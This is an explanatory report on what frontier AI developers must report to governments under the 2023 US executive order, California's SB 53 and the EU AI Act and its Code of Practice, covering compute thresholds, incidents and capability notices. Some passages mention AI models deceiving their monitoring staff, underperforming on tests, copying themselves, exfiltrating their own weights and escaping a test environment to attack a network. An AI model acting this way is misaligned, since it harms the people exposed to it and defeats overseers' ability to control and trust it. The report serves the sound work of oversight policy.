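# What AI developers must report to governments: compute thresholds, incidents and dangerous capabilities

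## Three reasons a developer may have to notify a government

AI reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell a public authority certain things about them. The European Union and California already have such laws, and those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The laws apply to only a small group of developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the law, a developer may have to report because of the size of a model, a harmful event, a product release or the end of a quarter. A test result showing that a model has become dangerous is rarely enough on its own to require a report.

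### Training and how to measure it

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a structure that its designers choose. Training means running large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) divides a model's life into development and deployment. The largest part of development is pre-training, the long run on broad data that gives the model its general knowledge. Engineers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of specialised examples, improve it using people's ratings of its answers, and train it to use software tools. At deployment, outsiders can use the model. A company can also use a model for its own work, including research, before any outsider has seen it. This internal use matters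 for reporting because people outside the company may not know about it.

Training computation, or "compute", is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. Compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues liken compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed like the speed of the car. In a worked example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, roughly 1,000 such chips would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, and roughly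 10,000 would take a year to reach the 10^26 in California's law. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so more would be needed.

A compute threshold is a legal threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about what to count towards it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time. The EU's AI Act and California's statute also count computation from later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run has ended.

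### Tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The evaluator picks a harm, identifies the tasks involved in causing it, and gives the model those tasks or safe substitutes. The evaluator often uses a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability. The test produces a score, and someone has to decide what score is alarming.

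Companies try to make that decision ahead of time. A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt should follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example in its *Issue Brief* of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers set these thresholds in published safety frameworks, some more firmly than others. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reviewed the frameworks in September 2025 for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and found that only xAI's named the specific tests the company would use to track dangerous abilities. Even xAI had not decided which scores would require a response.

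The thresholds in company frameworks are still the companies' own rules. California now requires its largest developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, but lets them choose the levels. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some frameworks provide for telling government authorities when a model reaches a threshold, but this falls short of a law requiring companies to do so.

### Three triggers, and two other occasions

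A report's trigger is the event that makes it due. Three kinds of trigger matter most here, and each has a familiar equivalent at a chemical plant.

A developer must file a *compute notice* when a model has used, or will use, more than a set amount of training computation. Similarly, a chemical plant may have to register with an inspector if it stores more than a set amount of solvent, so that the inspector knows where the large stores are even if nothing has gone wrong. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it.

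A developer must file an *incident report* when a listed harmful or dangerous event has happened. Some lists also include near misses, in which something failed but nobody was hurt. California gives developers 15 days after discovering what its law calls a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer must give a *capability notice* when it finds that a model has a listed dangerous ability, whether or not any harm has followed. Similarly, if an engineer at the chemical works tests a tank and finds that it would burst under pressure, the owner has to tell the inspector even though the tank is still whole. But unlike the weak tank, a model with a dangerous ability isn't necessarily defective. Customers may be paying for exactly that ability, such as being very good at finding flaws in software, so a capability notice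 need not mean that the developer has done anything wrong.

Only proposals describe this last trigger in detail. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines an AI programme run by the US government and recommends that its technical teams report to the leadership whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. They would also report at regular intervals and each time they scale up the computation by a set amount. The argument for having all three triggers is that each would catch some dangers that the others miss.

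Laws require reports on two other occasions, regardless of what the developer's tests found. The first is the release of a new model, when the developer must publish or file a document about it. The second is a regular deadline. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate to the state in writing.

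### What brings a company under a law, and what makes it report

Compute thresholds appear in most of these laws, but in California a developer does not have to notify the government when it crosses one. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, uses 10^26 operations to define which developers it covers. A developer is covered once it starts training a model that it intends to take past that figure. It does not have to give notice then, or when the model passes the figure. The state's reporting portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes, takes two kinds of submission: critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries on internal use. The page lists no form for reporting a large training run or a dangerous capability.

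California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations is a *coverage test*, the condition that decides whether a law applies to a developer or model at all. Crossing it does not itself require a report. Similarly, a workplace law might require firms with more than 500 employees to report serious accidents. Hiring a 501st employee brings a firm under that law, but it has to report only when a serious accident happens. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold both brings a model under stricter rules and gives the developer two weeks to submit a notice. Saying only that a law "has a compute threshold" therefore doesn't make clear whether crossing it requires a notice.

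California's release report must summarise a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so it may well include findings from dangerous-capability evaluations. It is still not a capability notice, because the developer must publish it when it releases a model, whether the results are alarming or reassuring. The report goes on the company's website, where officials can read it along with everyone else. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish this report.

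Under the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to report models that crossed a compute threshold. Their reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, but no test result, however bad, created a separate duty. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the order also never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report that particular abilities had emerged.

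### What each trigger can tell an official

Compute is knowable first, because a developer has to reserve chips and plan the size of a training run before it begins. The EU's AI Act relies on this. Pistillo and colleagues report that, according to one of its recitals, providers can know before training is complete whether a model will meet the threshold. An incident is knowable only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it. A dangerous ability becomes knowable somewhere in between, at a moment that is hard to predict, because there must be a model to test, though not necessarily a finished one, and abilities sometimes surprise the people who built it. Tests also find only the abilities they are designed to detect, and Pistillo and colleagues observe that general-purpose models are so open-ended that an ability may go undetected. A duty to report dangerous abilities therefore gives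 little protection unless developers also have some duty to test for them.

Outsiders can check a compute figure more easily than an incident or a dangerous capability. Companies that rent out computing power already bill by the chip-hour, so their records can be used to estimate how much a customer has used. But the industry has no standard way to measure compute, and a developer might evade the threshold by combining several smaller models. Incidents sometimes have victims or witnesses, and California's portal accepts reports from the public. That helps little when only a company's own monitoring staff could notice the incident, such as when a model deceives them.

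Checking a model's capabilities requires access to the model and people who know how to draw those capabilities out. An official who lacks either must rely on the developer's word. This difficulty shapes the law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's annual review of the statute's definitions must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else can verify this. A definition based on computation meets both criteria reasonably well, while one based on test results would meet them poorly because the tests come later and mostly happen in private.

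Ranked by how useful the information is, the three fall in nearly the reverse order. A compute figure is a crude proxy for danger. An incident report is good evidence that a danger was real, but it comes after the event. A finding in California's statute describes incident reporting as a way for government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge", yet three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the same statute require death, injury or some other harm. The capability result is the most useful of the three for an official who wants to know what a model could do before it does it. The Frontier Model Forum judges that capability thresholds have a more direct link to potential hazards than compute does, but notes that they can miss how people will actually use a system after release.

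Heim and Koessler conclude from a similar comparison that regulators should use compute as an initial filter and then rely on finer measures, such as capability evaluations, to decide what safeguards a model needs. This seems right, but it assumes that the evaluation results reach the regulator in time to affect the decision.

The assumption matters most for the strictest kind of rule proposed, a capability-triggered halt, which requires training to stop once a model is found to have crossed a capability threshold. A company that imposes such a rule on itself already has the test results, but a government does not. A compute notice shows that a large run is under way, but not what the model can do. A release report arrives when training is largely over, a quarterly summary may arrive up to three months after the result it describes, and an incident report may arrive after the harm that the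 halt was supposed to prevent. Unless the law requires developers to report the crossing itself, the government learns of it only when the developer chooses to disclose it or another report happens to be due.

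## Executive Order 14110 and compute as a stand-in for danger

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it lasted just under fifteen months. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it introduced the first working compute threshold. Whether a developer had to report depended on its model's size, and the report had to include the results of dangerous-capability tests.

### What developers had to report

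*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" without mentioning computation. The model must be trained on broad data, be useful in a wide range of contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria falls under the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

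Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, and applying it to a finished one takes expert testing. Section 4.2 of the order instead based reporting on technical conditions, which are easier to apply, and required the Secretary of Commerce to define them and keep them updated. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This interim rule could therefore exclude a model that met the definition and include one whose tests had all been reassuring.

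For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised scientific models need far less computation than general ones, but some are still dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. But MegaSyn designs molecules, so a threshold for models trained on biological sequences might well have missed it. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that it may be hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and to decide what share should count when the data are mixed.

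The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report three things "on an ongoing basis". The first was any current or planned training, including its physical and digital security. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model) and how the company protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests and what the company had done in response.

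The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software, or copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that to report.

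The order also required anyone who acquired, built or held a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would need around 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. It would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, so the two thresholds apply to roughly the same class of developer. The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented machines to train large models.

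### Commerce's quarterly timetable

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to collect the information for the first time from companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also handles export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would set up a standing system.

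Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

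The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, and the bureau added a fourth, any other information bearing on a model's safety or on national security. Its explanation of the rule mentions "any potentially dangerous capabilities" that developers had identified, which shows that officials wanted these results. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated their total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

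But the draft did not require companies to report an alarming result when it appeared. Suppose a company sends its notification on 15 April, receives the bureau's questions the same day and answers them by 15 May. On 20 May its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The next notification is due on 15 July, and even if the bureau again sends its questions that day, the company has until 14 August to answer. It could therefore lawfully wait 86 days to report the finding. Officials could learn of it sooner by asking for clarification of an earlier answer, but only if they knew what to ask. The same timetable would have given officials up to six months' warning of a large training run.

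The draft is also unclear about models whose training has finished. The bureau's explanation refers to "additions, updates, or changes" since the last report, which seems to include new test results. But the regulatory text covers only whether the company has carried out or plans a large training run, or has acquired or plans to acquire a large cluster. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in last year's model, but had no such run or acquisition to declare, could have argued that it had nothing to report.

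The order requires companies to report "on an ongoing basis" but sets no deadline for any particular result. Commerce, which had to turn the phrase into a procedure, read it as a report every three months, though it could be read more strictly to mean that companies must report results as they come in.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. AGORA's database entry for the Commerce rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), is based on a copy from November 2024 and lists the rule as not finalised. Pistillo and colleagues wrote that a second Trump order, 14179, then required a review of everything done under the Biden order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They called the fate of the proposed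 rules uncertain. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, includes some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

### Why lawmakers reach for compute

Executive Order 14110 described the danger it was meant to address, but its reporting threshold was based on training compute, which does not measure that danger directly. There are good reasons for this, mostly to do with timing and proof.

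The link between computation and ability rests on scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers have observed across many models. As developers increase computation, along with data and parameters, a model's loss falls. Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, such as its guesses at the next word of a text. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily cheat on computation as a measure, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a company could lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

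Computation also costs money, so a compute threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25. These 2024 figures assume a rental price they call optimistic and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A developer can also estimate a run's compute before training, and outsiders can check it against a data centre's records without seeing the model or its training data.

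Capability tests do badly on nearly all of these points. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no standard method, that two competent evaluators may reach different conclusions, that thorough testing is slow and expensive, and that a developer could train a model to underperform on the relevant tests. It is also much harder for a test to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

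Abilities can also appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a nearly correct answer gets no marks. This may not matter much to a regulator, because a nearly correct recipe for a weapon may not work, while a correct one does. Such surprises are a reason to look closely at every very large model, and to doubt that anyone can say in advance how much compute makes a model dangerous.

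### How a fixed number ages

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 includes a reason for choosing that figure over a larger or smaller one. She also argues that the relationship between computation and ability is changing too quickly for any fixed figure to stay meaningful, since better data and training methods now produce much of the improvement that used to require extra computation.

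If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls threefold every year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A developer could then build a model with that ability and, under the 2023 order, would have owed no report. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost would fall from $70 million to under $8 million. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, which would reduce the cost further, to roughly $4 million.

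The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Research that Pistillo and colleagues cite found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which puts the two-year figure at 1.6 × 10^25. A twofold rate would give 2.5 × 10^25 and a fivefold rate 4 × 10^24, so the figure is well below 10^26 in all three cases.

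Improvements made after the main training run add to this. Heim and Koessler estimate that these improvements are equivalent to five to 20 times more training computation, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate five to 30 times. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained on 10^26. Counting the extra computation towards the threshold makes little difference, because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total in Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures. A developer can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to reach comparable abilities with much less computation.

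A training total also leaves out the computation that a developer or customer uses when running the model, for example by letting it work through a problem at length or try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole threshold approach, because a model below the threshold could in use become as powerful as one above it. A rule that tried to count this computation would depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer can't know when training begins. The effect does have some limit. The same paper notes that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

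Leading developers tend to use more training compute over time, but not for every new model. Heim and Koessler report that the computation in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company at 10^26 operations today would be at 1.6 × 10^27 in two years, and the models below the threshold would come from followers, who reach an old ability with less compute after the leaders have had time to study it. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

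As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold also catches more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meanwhile, a fixed threshold misses more and more of the abilities it was meant to catch. Raising it would reduce the workload but miss more of these abilities, and lowering it would do the reverse.

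Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures so that computation isn't the only criterion. The index is the more important part, because a percentile of computation alone would rise as the largest models grew, and an ability that came to need less computation would fall even further below it. Others have proposed "effective compute", which would adjust the amount of computation for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation, but Pistillo and colleagues observe that nobody has agreed how to calculate it. The 2023 order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to change the threshold without going back to the President, but the September 2024 proposal kept it at 10^26.

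### A filter, and what gets past it

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's premise. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and the errors compound. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and each stage affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler object that Hooker criticizes thresholds as a measure of danger, when regulators should use them, and mostly do, only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar view, attributing the popularity of thresholds in law to how easily, if imperfectly, they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

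Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it first appears. She shows small models beating much larger ones, such as Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming BLOOM, with 176 billion. But a model with few parameters can still use a lot of training computation if it is trained on enough data. Most of her examples are also far below either legal threshold, so they provide little evidence of how much ability varies among models near 10^26.

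Still, calling the threshold a filter does not fully answer her, because a filter can miss dangerous models. Stopping a harmless model only creates paperwork, which the Commerce Department estimated at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies together, a trivial burden for firms of this size. But a dangerous model that gets through escapes the closer look, because the law requires the finer tests only for models the filter has stopped. Heim and Koessler's case therefore depends on such misses being rare, and better algorithms make them more common. The two expect this change to be gradual enough for regulators to keep up by revising the threshold. That may be right, but the regulator would need the authority to revise it and enough staff to notice when it should. Pistillo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold lower than seems necessary, as a safety margin. This seems sensible where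 the only consequence is a notice, since a mistaken report takes little work.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study of such questions in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results the following June. It distinguishes thresholds by what they measure and finds a precedent for each kind in other fields of law.

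| What the threshold measures | Precedent in another field | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its number of staff | Employers with at most ten staff are partly exempt from keeping injury records | At any time |
| The cost of a model, such as training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
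| The model itself, such as its test results | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products | After development |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. They reject ordinary measures of company size, because a fairly small firm can build a very influential model and a huge firm may only be experimenting. They conclude that training compute "should not be used alone", and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first screen that is easy to apply. For rules meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities, they think evaluation results may be the appropriate basis.

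They are less sure that such a threshold would work yet, because it is unclear which evaluations deserve trust. It is also hard to require precautions during training if a developer learns only afterward that the rule applies. They cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very few complied. A law that relied on a company's own capability tests would risk the same result, since a company that ran no test, or interpreted an alarming score leniently, would have nothing to report.

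A compute threshold could close part of that gap if it were used differently than in 2023. Lawmakers could use it to determine, before training starts, which developers must test their models and let outsiders check the results. Developers would then have to report any dangerous finding separately, without waiting for the next quarterly report.

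## The European Union: notice of compute, incident reports and model reports

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide, usually before training starts, which developers must test their models for severe risks. It is less clear whether they must then tell anyone about a dangerous result, because the answer depends on several articles of the Act, non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

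### A legal test based on capability

The Act's rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider". Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

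Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators should judge with appropriate tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and marks no changes to the article.

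Computation is therefore only imperfect evidence that a model meets the legal test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise as the leading models improve, so a model could stop meeting it because competitors had overtaken it, even if it was as dangerous as before. The definition only compares a model with its rivals and, unlike a company's own capability thresholds, doesn't mention any particular danger.

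### Estimating compute before a run

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start before training does. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when the estimate is finished. A company that finishes such an estimate on 1 March must notify by 15 March, even if training doesn't start until April. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if it later crosses the threshold.

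The total should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning of 0.8 × 10^24. It also uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training examples with another model, and keeps only the best tenth of them. The guidelines count the computation spent on all the examples, including the discarded ones, because the company needed the full set to find the good ones. The total is therefore 1.13 × 10^25, and the company must notify the Commission. If it counted only the examples it kept, it would get 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

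Developers can leave out the computation used for evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments whose results they discard. When they distill a larger model into a smaller one, they can also leave out the computation used to train the larger model. They do have to count the computation used to generate private training data with it, but this may take far less computation than training it did. A distilled model can therefore stay below the 10^25 threshold while acquiring much of its ability from a model well above that threshold.

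A company that modifies another company's model may also have to notify the Commission. The Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

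The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. It does not have to describe the model's abilities or the provider's planned safeguards.

### Contesting the presumption, and designation

A provider can submit arguments with its notice to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. It won't accept planned safeguards as a reason, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

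Under this procedure, the Commission receives test results at notification only from providers trying to show that their models are less capable than their size suggests. A provider with alarming results has no reason to contest the presumption, so it can send just the compute figure.

If the arguments succeed, the model leaves the group, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it supplied turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. For example, a company that won an exemption using forecasts of mediocre benchmark scores would have to go back to the Commission if tests showed that the finished model matched the market leaders. This is a kind of capability notice, but it applies only to companies that have already won an exemption, and it still concerns how advanced the model is in general.

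Under Article 52, the Commission can also add a model to the group on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model but didn't, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

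Designation lets the Commission reach a dangerous model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. But someone at the Commission or on the panel must first learn that the model exists and suspect that it is unusually capable. That is more likely once the model is on sale than while it is in training.

### Strong test results below 10^25

Suppose a company trains a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and its tests show the model matches the best ones on the market. The Act and the guidelines seem to differ on whether the company must notify the Commission.

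The text of the Act favours a duty to notify. Article 52 applies whenever a model meets the first condition in Article 51, which is having high-impact capabilities. Under a separate paragraph, the figure of 10^25 is grounds for presuming that a model has such capabilities, but the article does not make it the only way to meet the condition. The European Commission's summary of Article 52 describes the duty as arising when a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", although the summary has no legal force.

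The guidelines support the opposite reading. According to two of their footnotes, until the Commission adopts a delegated act that changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, a company has to give notice only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The first footnote could be read narrowly because it belongs to a sentence about the presumption. The second is harder to read that way because it calls these the only requirements that trigger the obligation to notify. On this reading, the company in the example does not have to give notice, however well its model scores.

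But the same guidelines also classify a model as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and require its provider to comply with the relevant obligations from then on. It would be odd if the provider had to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that the model existed.

The legal argument for a duty to notify is stronger, because the guidelines can't narrow the Act and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. In practice, a company that follows the footnotes faces little risk of a penalty, since the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on its guidelines. The Commission's position also has a practical justification, because without agreed benchmarks, companies could reasonably disagree about whether a model "matches" the most advanced ones, and a fine for guessing wrong would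 be hard to defend.

The Commission already has the power to settle the matter by adopting a delegated act that names benchmarks and scores. Such an act would create a real but limited capability notice. Timing would remain a problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage of the Act's preamble acknowledging that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood after it reaches the market.

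Even then, little would change for the largest models. Their providers have already notified the Commission based on compute, and Article 52 does not require a second notice when a later test reveals a dangerous capability.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice sets out how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its chapter on severe risks, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

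The Code's time limits depend on the harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

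The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also requires a report when the provider suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

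The duty covers a model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, so it applies before release. If an unreleased model breaks out of its isolated test environment and attacks another company's network, the developer should report the incident within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Code's cybersecurity category also includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.

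Providers do not have to report near misses separately. If a provider has noticed a pattern of near misses connected to a serious incident, it includes the pattern in its report on that incident. A test showing that a model could disable a power grid isn't a serious incident either, because no disruption has happened. The Code covers such results through two other documents, the safety framework and the model report.

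### The safety framework and the model report

In its Safety and Security Framework, a signatory describes how it will manage severe risks across all its models. For each main type of risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and when the company will run quick tests during training, which might depend on time, compute or the stage of development.

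A company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model's compute, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Officials can therefore see, often well before release, which results the company would consider alarming, though the framework need not include the model's actual results.

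Samwald and colleagues say the Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's severe risks. It must explain how the company ran and scored each test, how the company tried to bring out the model's full abilities and, where possible, how people performed on the same tasks. It must also compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more.

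The random samples are a sensible precaution, because a low score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it refused to answer and the evaluators recorded each refusal as a failure. An official can't tell which from the score alone, but might be able to by reading the model's answers. The report must also contain any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

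The company must give the Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify releasing the model and describe any developments that change the wider picture of risk, but it doesn't have to include the full evaluation results. The Office may therefore receive the company's conclusion at release and much of the evidence up to three weeks later.

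After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety argument no longer holds, for example because of a material change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or a near miss. The original report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. If a company has listed "the model reaches the next biological risk tier" and later tests show that it has, the company must revise the report and send it to the Office within five business days of confirming the revision. This works much like a capability notice for models already on sale. However, the Code sets no firm limit on the whole process, a weakness, because the company only has to complete the revision "within a reasonable amount of time".

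A company must send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as an earlier reference model.

### A tier crossed during training

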